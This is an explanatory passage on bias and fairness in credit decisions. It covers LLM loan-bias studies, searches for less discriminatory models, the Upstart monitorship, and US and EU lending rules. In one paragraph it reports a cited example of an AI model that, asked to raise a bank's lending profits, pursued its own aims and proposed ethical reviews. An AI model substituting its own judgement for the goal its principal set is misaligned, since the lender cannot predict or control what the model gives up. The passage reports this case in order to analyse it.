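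When Bowen and colleagues replaced the racial label with names that most people perceive as Black or white, the gaps shrank to 1.3 points in approvals and 0.10 points in the interest rate. When they used cities with large or small Black populations instead of names, the interest rate gap was 0.06 points and there was no significant gap in approvals.

The team then restored the racial labels and added "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%. An instruction to comply with fair-lending law reduced the approval gap by about 70% and the interest-rate gap by about 30%. Each instruction in effect acted as a penalty of unknown size. The first also caused an unrequested drop of 0.11 points in the average rate for white applicants.

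A model may also pursue a different aim from the one the lender set. In an example from *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), a fictional bank asked for ways to raise lending profits by 25% within 18 months. The model objected to targeting vulnerable people and proposed an ethical review, staff training and loans that help customers build a credit history. The refusal may well have been right, but a lender cannot tell in advance how much profit such a model will give up, or for what purpose.

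Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, are more doubtful about instructions. They gave 197 simulated mortgage applications to five openly available models from 2024. When the applications included income, debts and other financial details, the models charged Black applicants 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points more on average. The gap was 0.14 points when they told one model that it was a white loan officer, and 0.07 points when they told it that it was a Black loan officer. Because such small changes in wording mattered, they suspect that an instruction to avoid bias hides the problem without removing it. They instead adjusted the models' internal calculations, which reduced the disparities by a third on average.

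Newer models have done better on tests of this kind. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about loans, jobs and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. The models rated some applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions on others, and ranked others in sets of four. None of the 36 differences between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

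This is good evidence that large gaps based on names have disappeared from these models' decisions, at least under these instructions. It is weaker evidence about small gaps in lending, because the loan files came from only 12 basic profiles and the ranking test could not rule out a penalty as large as the one found in an earlier study of charitable aid. When given identical applications under different names, the models also nearly always identified the test, which may have changed their behaviour. The order in which applicants were listed affected the ranking at least as much as race appeared to, and being listed first raised an applicant by about a tenth of a place.

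The profiles came from *AgentFairBench* (2026), in which a model must approve or refuse a loan application and assign it one of five price tiers. Depending on the variant, the model must decide directly, reason step by step, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or apply "the stated criteria uniformly". None of the variants includes the loss on a default or the largest acceptable gap, so a model can pass by treating names equally even if its approval cutoff would bankrupt the lender.

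A model can also represent race internally even when its decisions show no bias. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave an open model from Google 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with Black- and white-sounding names and found no bias in its approvals. But when they amplified the model's internal representation of race, many decisions flipped. A lender that has tested a model with one set of instructions should therefore test it again whenever the instructions change.

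A more cautious design would use the language model only to extract facts from documents and leave the decision to a formula with stated costs and limits. This makes the trade-off visible, but bias can still enter through the facts. *MortarBench* (2026) tested models on the bank statements in mortgage files by inserting deposits from senders with English or non-English names and asking which deposits might come from abroad. The models flagged 15.7% of the deposits with English names and a far higher share of those with non-English names. If a flagged deposit leads to extra checks or doesn't count towards the applicant's funds, the formula will treat two equally good applicants differently, even though names are not among its inputs.

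## Searching for a less discriminatory model

With one cutoff for everyone, the lender in the invented example can have either an adverse impact ratio of 0.75 and a profit of 6,800, or a ratio of 1 and a profit of 3,800. For anything in between, it needs different data or a different model. Rent records would help, but if the lender can't get them, it can still train another model on the data it has.

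### Why equally accurate models approve different people

A model's accuracy depends on how many mistakes it makes, not on whom they affect. The lender now makes 57 mistakes, approving 12 people who will default and refusing 45 who would repay. A second model that made the same number of each kind of mistake, but spread them differently across applicants, would be just as accurate.

| Result | Current model, A | Current model, B | Second model, A | Second model, B |
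|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good applicants approved | 74 | 54 | 68 | 60 |
| Future defaulters approved | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| False declines | 15 | 30 | 21 | 24 |
| Total approvals | 80 | 60 | 74 | 66 |

Both models earn 6,800, but the second has an adverse impact ratio of 0.89.

Real models can differ in this way because training involves chance. The software may use a starting number, called a seed, to draw a random sample of past loans or process them in a random order. Developers also make choices with no single right answer, such as which of two overlapping variables to keep or how to fill in a missing income. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a prediction task almost always has many models of about equal accuracy, which researchers call model multiplicity. They infer that a model with a smaller gap almost always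 exists too, although the reduction may be small, for instance when a model makes few mistakes to redistribute.

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out how accurate a model must be before some gap in approvals becomes unavoidable. In the example, a perfect model would approve the 89 people in group A and the 84 in group B who would repay, and earn 17,300. The cheapest way to equalise approvals would be to refuse five good applicants in group A, at a cost of 500, so a gap is unavoidable only if the lender earns more than 16,800. The lender earns 6,800, so the groups' different default rates alone can't explain its gap. But the calculation assumes knowledge of who will repay, so the lender can't use it to work out how to build the better model.

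### How a search works

A typical search has four steps:

1. The lender trains many candidate models, varying the seed, the sample of past loans, the variables or the settings.
2. It tests them on loans it did not use for training and discards any that fall below an accuracy floor.
3. It picks the remaining model with the smallest approval gap.
4. It checks that model on a third set of data.

The lender needs to know or estimate applicants' race for the last two steps, but the model does not use race. Some participants in *The Fair Lending Model* described training thousands of candidate models and accepting a 1% to 2% loss in performance.

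Most searches stay within one type of model. Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, call this a vertical search and recommend also searching horizontally, by comparing different types of model early in development. This adds little work because there are only a few types to compare. They demonstrate the approach on public data on US mortgages from 2021, which do not show whether borrowers repaid, so the demonstration cannot establish which type predicts default best.

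The type of model can matter a good deal. Laufer and colleagues compared logistic regression, a single decision tree and a random forest, which combines many trees. On both data sets, the random forest served the imagined firm's interests best but also had the largest gap. Alcarva's neural network showed the same pattern. A lender that adopts a more flexible model for its accuracy may therefore start its search from a wider gap.

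In 2024, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun published an exact method that can replace trial and error for linear models, which are simple models that add up weighted inputs as a scorecard does. As Laufer and colleagues describe it, the method limits the rates of false positives and false negatives on a fixed data set. It uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimising when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. According to *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024), the method can either find a less discriminatory alternative or refute the claim that one exists. A refutation applies only to linear models on that data set, so a different type of model could still do better.

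Without such restrictions, the problem is harder. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory set of decisions at a given level of performance is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. They also proved that a firm with full information about the population could quickly get as close to the minimum as it liked. Real lenders have only samples, so the second proof doesn't guarantee them a good result, but it weakens the excuse that the search would take too much computation.

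### Whether lenders should have to search

In a US disparate-impact case, the claimant usually has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative existed, which is hard without access to the model. Black and colleagues want the lender to show, when it justifies its model, that it searched reasonably for such an alternative. They argue that a lender can hardly call a model necessary if modest effort would have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap between groups. Developers already train many versions to find the most accurate one, so measuring the gap for each adds little work.

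A lender under this duty would have to collect or estimate group membership, test for disparities before and after launch, record why it ended its search, and have a procedure for adopting any less discriminatory model it finds. Black and colleagues would expect it to at least make every investment that pays for itself, and to put in more effort where the disparity is larger. In the example, rent records add 800 to profit, so the lender should buy them if they cost less than that.

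Black and colleagues deny that searching for a less discriminatory model is affirmative action, because a developer who compares models makes no decision about an individual based on race. That defence is easiest to accept when the candidate models differ only by chance, and more open to challenge when a developer removes a variable because of its effect on one group.

Lenders' duty to search for a less discriminatory model was never firmly established, although *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* says the CFPB requires them to find and adopt fairer models. In 2023, a CFPB official called rigorous searches "a critical component of fair lending compliance management", but Black and colleagues point out that officials' remarks are not formal policy. Since the CFPB's April 2026 rule, the case for such a duty rests mainly on housing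 law, state law or new legislation.

Sceptics doubt that the search is workable. A 2022 blog post by Pace complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed" (quoted in Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*). A lender that has tried a thousand models cannot rule out that the next would be better. Other critics expect the improvements to disappear when the model is used on new applicants. It is also unclear how much extra cost a lender must accept to narrow the gap between groups. HUD wrote in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some increase in cost does not by itself rule out an alternative.

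### Whether the gains survive on new data

A model can appear less discriminatory than the others by chance. Suppose 100 models all have a true approval gap of 20 percentage points, and the lender tests each on a fresh sample of 1,000 applicants per group. The measured gaps would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the smallest of the 100 would be about 15 points. The lender would believe it had cut the gap by a quarter, though the true gap would still be 20 points. This effect is weaker if the lender tests every model on the same applicants, because the models then share much of the same sampling error.

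Laufer and colleagues measured how much of the improvement remains on new data. For each method they trained 10,000 models, repeatedly drew up to 100 of them, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of data and tested it on another. On a large data set used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the chosen model's gap was 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points smaller than the candidates' average. Random forests also performed slightly better overall, while logistic regression performed worse. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already small, no reduction was statistically significant. The chosen model had the smallest gap of the 100 on the test data in only 0.4% to 1.8% of trials, about the same as picking at random.

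Even on the larger data set, the chosen model was often not the best of the 100 on new data. With random forests, it was the best in only 30% to 37% of trials. A lender searching in good faith will therefore often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues warn against penalising firms for this, a step some legal scholars have suggested. Such a penalty would also give lenders a reason not to search.

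A claimant can also exploit chance patterns in past data. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data, and everyone in its newer data. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no approval gap on the newer data, but is useless for lending. By the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have seen all the data, leaving none for a fair test. A court would then have to judge how an alternative is likely to perform on future applicants. Laufer and colleagues suggest being more suspicious of an alternative that is much more complex than the lender's model, because complex models can more easily fit the quirks of old data.

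### When to stop

Hays and colleagues propose that a lender stop when the expected benefit of training one more model is less than the cost. The expected reduction in the gap is

(chance that the next model beats the best so far) × (average improvement if it does).

The lender knows neither number, so the method puts a ceiling on each. A gap cannot fall below zero, so the improvement can't exceed the smallest gap found so far. The chance of beating the record shrinks as the search goes on. After t models, where t is at least 2, it is at most

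1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)),

where δ is the risk the lender accepts that this ceiling will fail at some point in the search. With δ at 5%, the chance is at most 7.3% after 101 models and 1.0% after 1,001. If the best gap so far is 15 points, the next model will narrow it by an average of at most 1.1 points in the first case and 0.15 in the second.

Suppose training a model costs 1 and the lender values each one-point reduction in the gap at 10. The lender should stop once the ceiling falls below 0.1 points, which takes about 1,550 models if the best gap stays at 15. The ceiling is cautious because it allows for any better model having no gap at all. If the lender can assume that models with smaller gaps are at least as rare as those with larger ones, the ceiling halves. The guarantee covers every step of the search at once, so the lender can check its results after each model and decide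 whether to train another.

Hays and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets with three types of model. For each pairing, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 records and trained 5,000 models on each sample. The largest and smallest gaps often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, the expected gain per additional model had dropped to hundredths of a percent. In several cases, this took fewer than ten models.

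Hays and colleagues could calculate these true gains only because they had trained the whole pool in advance. A lender would have to rely on the ceiling, which generally led to training tens of extra models, and more for logistic regression and for mortgage data.

A tiny gain may still be worth having. For a lender with 10,000 applicants from group B, narrowing the gap by a hundredth of a percentage point means approving one more of them. The models in the study cost about $0.00004 each to train, and at that price a lender would have trouble defending stopping at 60 models. Large lenders' models cost far more. They are also trained on many more records, so they probably vary less from one training run to the next, and retraining may bring smaller gains.

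The data sets are another reason not to treat 60 as a rule for lenders, because none of them records repayment. The models instead predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, had a job or received a mortgage.

The guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure that the lender fixes in advance. It doesn't rule out improvements from other variables, new data or a different definition of default. A lender could choose a procedure that produces almost the same model every time, then truthfully certify that more runs were pointless, even though it hadn't done a useful search. The guarantee also excludes searches that use earlier results to decide what to try next, as many efficient methods do. And it assumes that a model's measured gap does not become a more reliable guide to its true gap as the search finds models with smaller measured gaps.

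The method also cannot determine how much a smaller gap is worth. But it can be run in reverse, using the point where a lender stopped searching to infer how little the lender must have valued reducing the gap further. A regulator could then ask whether that value was reasonable.

### Searching from outside

If the burden of proof stays with claimants, they need a way to search for a less discriminatory model without the lender's resources. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the frontier between predictive performance and the approval gap instead of training a model to rival the lender's. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits a curve to their results and uses a formula to predict where the frontier lies for a model as large as the lender's. If the lender's model lies far from that frontier, better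 alternatives should exist.

The claimant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on. Courts might be more willing to order a lender to disclose these than the model itself. But Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data, and according to Black and colleagues, courts do not accept a hypothetical or speculative alternative. A claimant might therefore be able to use a predicted frontier to get a judge to order more disclosure, but still need an actual model to win the case.

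### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public account of a search for a less discriminatory version of a working credit model concerns Upstart, a US company whose platform assesses and prices loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights group, objected to Upstart's use of data on applicants' education. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

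Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold below which the monitor looked for alternatives. The monitor used optimisation software to try many combinations of Upstart's variables, adjusted the model's settings and retrained it. The monitor ruled out alternatives that created significant new disparities for other groups. Most candidates predicted too poorly or did not improve the ratio, but two looked promising.

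| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction error, in points on Upstart's measure | +4.8 | +15.3 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have raised the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group the monitor tested. Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have increased its revenue. But the lenders and investors would have borne the losses, and they could have moved their money elsewhere.

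The profit estimates may overstate the cost of using an alternative model because they assume that the predictions of Upstart's existing model are correct, so any disagreement counts as the alternative's mistake. When the monitor compared how well the models identified borrowers who actually defaulted, Model 2 did as well as Upstart's. Model 4 missed more defaulters but wrongly flagged fewer people who repaid.

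The monitor decided to accept a less accurate model if its average error fell within the range where the existing model's average would probably fall on similar data. It estimated this range as 10 points either side of the existing model's average. Model 2 qualified and Model 4 did not. Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had replaced its model before the analysis was complete. Black and colleagues note that the search took most of two years even with Upstart's cooperation, and argue that Upstart could have done it faster itself.

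Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the parties never agreed on the accuracy standard. Upstart compares two models directly on the same data. Suppose its existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five samples, and an alternative has errors of 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The existing model's average error is 100, with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 105 is within the monitor's range. But the alternative's error is 5 higher on every sample, so Upstart's test would reject it.

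Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell whether an alternative is less accurate, but it can't show whether the loss matters, because with enough data it would detect even a trivial difference. The monitor's range is flawed because it depends on the number of tests. Relman Colfax got a range of 10 points from five tests and estimated that 15 tests would give about 5 points. More testing would shrink the loss a lender has to accept, even though a given loss would do the same harm to its business.

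A limit fixed in advance avoids both problems. Relman Colfax reports that some lenders accept a 5% deterioration in a model's performance when they test it on later loans, and might apply the same limit to a fairer alternative. Such a lender would struggle to justify rejecting a model that narrows a racial gap if its performance were only 3% worse. A lender could also set the limit in money. If the lender in the example would give up 2% of its profit, it would consider any lawful model that earned at least 6,664.

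The monitor also checked whether a measured loss of accuracy lasts. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher on other loans from those years, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This suggests that small differences in accuracy measured during development can shrink once a model is in use. But this is a single comparison, and the monitor had chosen the alternative's variables using data that included the later loans, which may have made the alternative look more accurate than it was.

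Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations, including a search whenever a group's ratio falls below 0.90. Citing cost, it plans to use its most powerful search method mainly when the ratio is below 0.80. It rejected the monitor's standard for accuracy, saying that its funding depends on precise predictions. The monitor, Relman Colfax, replied that developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen measure, so an alternative will often score worse. It warned that a lender that insists on equal accuracy may rarely if ever adopt an alternative, and that its testing could become "window-dressing". Upstart says its stricter approach can still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

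The monitorship, which Black and colleagues cite as proof that a deliberate search can find workable alternatives, did find one in Model 2. But Model 2 counts as equally accurate only under the standard that Upstart rejected. In Relman Colfax's experience, improving fairness commonly means losing some accuracy. The claim that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists is therefore safest if "equally" allows some loss of accuracy, or if the reduction in discrimination can be very small.

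## Who sets the trade-off and who answers for it

Upstart and its monitor never agreed on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose, but the public could read both sides' arguments. At most lenders, staff decide this in private. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen, Koepke and others interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of US organizations about that process.

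### How lenders check a model

All the interviewees who worked at lenders covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending team. The team usually starts by checking whether each variable is a protected characteristic or a close proxy for one, and whether it has an intuitive link to creditworthiness. According to a former regulator, lenders often sort variables into a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a green list of those with a clear and defensible link to credit.

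These lists classify variables one at a time. A model with hundreds of inputs could combine several green variables into a good predictor of someone's race, so lenders also need to test the finished model. Before testing, many lenders rate each model by how directly it affects customers. Models that approve or price loans get the most thorough testing, which includes measures such as the adverse impact ratio.

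The tests vary widely. One institution compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't increase the differences between groups. The lender in the invented example would pass, because its model correctly predicts that 11% of group A and 16% of group B will default. Adding rent records would let the lender approve 20 more people in group B, but it wouldn't change the test result, because the group's average risk would stay the same. The lender therefore couldn't learn from this test that a less discriminatory model exists.

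Another lender often didn't run statistical tests on models that used ordinary credit data, partly because its staff weren't sure what they would change if they found a disparity.

When a test reveals a disparity, most lenders look for an alternative model through "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one variable, retrain the model and check whether the gap narrows. Several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models. A likely reason is that when a model has hundreds of overlapping variables, the rest can supply most of the information the removed one did.

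### Who decides whether to use a fairer model

The fair-lending team advises the business executives, who make the decision. One engineer explained that company policy allows an executive to reject a fairer model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. A lawyer at another institution did not think banks were expected to make unprofitable decisions to reduce a disparity.

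The credit act does not let lenders treat violations as a business expense, but in a disparate-impact case, the cost of a less discriminatory model helps determine whether there is a violation. An executive who rejects such a model because it would halve the lender's profit may be complying with the law, while one who rejects it when it would cost almost nothing is relying on nobody finding out.

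Many interviewees said their companies would accept almost no loss of performance. One vendor had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another described modellers who would reject an alternative model that scored 0.49 on their measure because the existing one scored 0.50. Yet the same companies might let the performance of a model in use fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Upstart's monitor made a similar comparison.

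Companies also used different measures of performance, such as AUC, accuracy or dollars lost, so whoever chose the measure had some control over the result.

### How legal worries limit the search

Lenders fear that a developer who sees applicants' race could be accused of using it. Many therefore separate the people who build models from those who test them for bias, and let only the testers see data on race and sex. Some don't show developers the test results either. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it, which led to a slow back-and-forth between the two teams. Another left a company partly because of this separation.

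Some lenders are relaxing it. One gives its developers an automatic tool that estimates a model's bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who ran 150 versions through it might infer the demographic data. The worry is understandable, but the limit also restricts the search for a less discriminatory model, which may take hundreds of attempts.

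Other lenders train many models without demographic data and use that data only to choose among the finished models. An engineer at one of these lenders said its lawyers were comfortable with this method. Another lender might consider it too risky, and regulators had given neither a definite answer.

Some interviewees welcomed this vagueness because it let them try better methods, while others said it let their companies do the minimum. When a lender wants to launch a model that has a disparate impact, its staff often write the regulator a memo describing the model, the test results, any alternatives they found and why they rejected them. One engineer saw a large gap between lenders that want to show they looked for alternatives and lenders that want to find them.

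### Why examiners mattered more than lawsuits

Lenders did this work mainly because they feared regulators. Bank examiners inspect lenders routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe they have suffered discrimination.

An interviewee at one institution said it searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant regulatory examination than to avoid being sued. Companies mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, although the law covers several other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

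The researchers conclude that routine supervision has been the key driver of fair-lending work. Their interviews are good evidence of what motivates the staff, because the staff had little reason to understate their idealism. The interviews are weaker evidence that supervision reduced discrimination, because the study did not measure approval gaps. It also included no small lenders or state regulators, and some interviewees may have been guarded.

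If the conclusion is right, lenders will probably do less testing now. Even before its April 2026 rule on disparate impact, the CFPB had said it would not pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reports that the OCC has also revised its policies to focus on issues that materially affect a bank's safety, soundness or legal compliance. Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, opposed a proposal to limit examiners' use of informal findings, warning that it would destroy federal bank supervision. That prediction seems exaggerated, but the interviewees said informal pressure had kept their programmes going.

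### What a refused applicant learns

An applicant can't inspect the model, but Regulation B requires the lender to send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice names the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, summarises the ban on discrimination, and either gives the main reasons for the refusal or tells the applicant how to request them. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and explain the applicant's right to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score too.

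The reasons a lender gives have to be specific, so it can't just say that the applicant's score was too low or that they failed to meet its internal standards. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the official commentary on the regulation allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the applicant had moved too recently. The commentary also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

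For a scorecard, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. The applicant in the first section got −3 points for income and −13 for a late payment. If people who only just passed averaged 2 points for income and 5 for late payments, the applicant fell short by 5 points on income and 18 on late payments, so the lender would list the late payment first.

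A complex model has no such table of points, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Suppose a model gives these default risks:

| | No late payment | One late payment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good income | 10% | 16% |
| Low income | 14% | 25% |

An applicant with a low income and one late payment has a 25% default risk, 15 points above someone with a good income and a clean record. How those 15 points are divided depends on which factor the lender changes first. If it starts from the good income and clean record and changes income first, income adds 4 points and the late payment adds 11. If it changes the late payment first, income adds 9 points and the late payment adds 6. A common solution is the Shapley value, from game theory, which averages over every possible order. It attributes 6.5 points to income and 8.5 to the late payment, making the late payment the main reason.

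The reasons in the notice depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. If the comparison is someone with a good income who also has one late payment, income explains the whole 9-point difference. Another valid comparison can produce a different notice. The notice also may not help the applicant qualify. With a cutoff of 16.7%, this applicant would be approved after fixing either problem, but a list of reasons doesn't show that.

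Applicants also can't learn from a notice how the lender chose its cutoff. Suppose the managers in the invented example worry about bad publicity and raise the assumed cost of a default from 500 to 600. The cutoff falls to 14.3%, and the lender refuses another 50 people, 30 of them in group B. Their notices would cite late payments, low income or short credit histories. Those would be accurate reasons why the model rated them riskier than other applicants, but the lender would have approved them with the same records the day before.

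A notice also concerns only one person. The 40 people refused in group B could all receive accurate reasons and still not learn that the lender had refused only 20 in group A. Applicants who get a loan on disappointing terms may learn even less, as many Apple Card customers discovered.

### The new federal guidance

Bank examiners are in a better position to ask about the cutoff. On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from vendors. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies say it is not enforceable and that examiners will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring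 models, which had an appendix on safety and compliance.

The OCC wants to reduce unnecessary burdens and match its examinations to each bank's risks. That makes sense for a small bank with a simple scorecard, but it gives an examiner less to cite when a larger bank has validated its model badly.

The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that can take actions themselves) because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes this for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI on their own. The agencies said they would soon ask for public input on banks' use of AI.

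The guidance also does not count fixed rules as models if they have no statistical or economic theory behind them, an exclusion that matters more for ordinary lending. Earnest's automatic refusal of applicants without a green card would probably fall outside the guidance, as would a rule against lending to anyone with a recent bankruptcy. Discrimination law still applies to such rules, but a bank could validate its scoring model thoroughly without ever examining them.

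The OCC partly filled the first gap on 4 November with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for all AI. The bulletin introduces a framework to help examiners evaluate how banks use AI, and it lists credit decisions first among those uses. But the OCC explains in a footnote that its April guidance still applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic. A bank that uses XGBoost to score applicants and a language model to read their bank statements therefore has to consult two documents, neither of which is binding.

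The framework's central idea is that controls may need to be stronger when a failure would do more harm, however simple the technology. In the OCC's example, a basic agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists some steps a bank might take, including defining what a system is allowed to do, naming an executive accountable for it, and deciding when a person should review its output. When rating a system's risk, the bank may consider whether a decision can be reversed and whether staff can explain it.

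None of these steps is compulsory. The OCC does not expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but it still expects them to obey the law and operate safely. The agency wants to encourage innovation without favouring any technology, and it plans to update the framework regularly as AI changes.

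Better Markets published its objections to the OCC's AI guidance for banks on 23 November. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group argues that the guidance fails to address the risk that AI will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason, leaving banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. The group also says the guidance omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

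The first objection is a fair criticism of the framework, although existing law requires lenders to give reasons for refusals whatever technology they use. The second is partly right, because the framework discusses boards and senior managers but says only that they "may" set limits and assign responsibility. The third also has some basis. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and says banks need not define a separate risk appetite for it, yet it suggests that a board may set one. A bank could follow both statements, since setting one is optional, but an examiner might reasonably wonder which approach the OCC prefers.

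A week earlier, the group had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. The audits would add more than individual explanations, because an auditor can compare thousands of applicants and ask why the lender chose its cutoff.

### European rules

EU law gives applicants more ways to question an automated decision. Its data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. A company may make them if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

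For years, credit bureaus could say that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected much of that defence in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it gave her only general information. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this rule, the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the lender could fail to explain it because it didn't know how the score worked. It is less clear how the ruling applies when the score is one of many things a lender considers.

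In February 2025 the Court clarified what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the credit check had used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might be.

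That could mean telling the applicant with a low income and a late payment that a clean payment record would have reduced the risk to 14% and led to approval. This is more useful than a US notice that lists two factors. A company that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests.

The EU's new consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess an applicant, the applicant can demand an explanation from a person, present their own case and ask for a review. The directive also bars lenders from using data from social networks. It generally allows a loan only if the assessment suggests that the borrower is likely to repay, which limits lenders' freedom to accept risky borrowers whose high interest payments make them profitable. But it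 doesn't say how likely repayment must be. In the invented example, 75% of the riskiest applicants would repay, and lenders could disagree about whether that is enough.

The AI Act classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of these systems will need to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders will have to assign competent staff to that oversight and assess the system's effects on fundamental rights. Applicants will be able to ask what role the system played in a decision. The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027.

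These laws make lenders explain and document more of what they do, and they rely heavily on people to catch mistakes. None of them sets the acceptable trade-off between profit and unequal approval rates.

### What a human reviewer can correct

A reviewer can approve each decision before it takes effect, or watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. Approving each decision is expensive because, at ten minutes per application, a lender that receives 1,000 a day would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Lenders therefore tend to reserve individual review for borderline cases and appeals.

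Whether this helps depends on what the reviewer knows. In the invented example, a reviewer might look at one of the 60 applicants with a 25% risk and see only the data that the model used. Approving this applicant would lose the lender 50 on average. If the scores are accurate, the reviewer can do no better than agree with the model every time. With new information, such as the rent records, the reviewer could pick out the safer applicants. Reviewers can also correct an error in a credit file or notice that an illness explains a missed payment.

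A reviewer can't see the approval gap in a single file. Each of the 40 refusals in group B looks correct on its own because the applicant is above the cutoff. People only question the cutoff or the choice of model when they compare many files. Even then, a reviewer told to apply the cutoff has no authority to change it.

Human judgement also has a mixed record in lending, as the loan examiners at the British high-cost lender and the underwriters at Earnest illustrate. These examples do not show how well people correct a model's recommendations, but they are reasons not to assume that adding a person makes decisions fairer.

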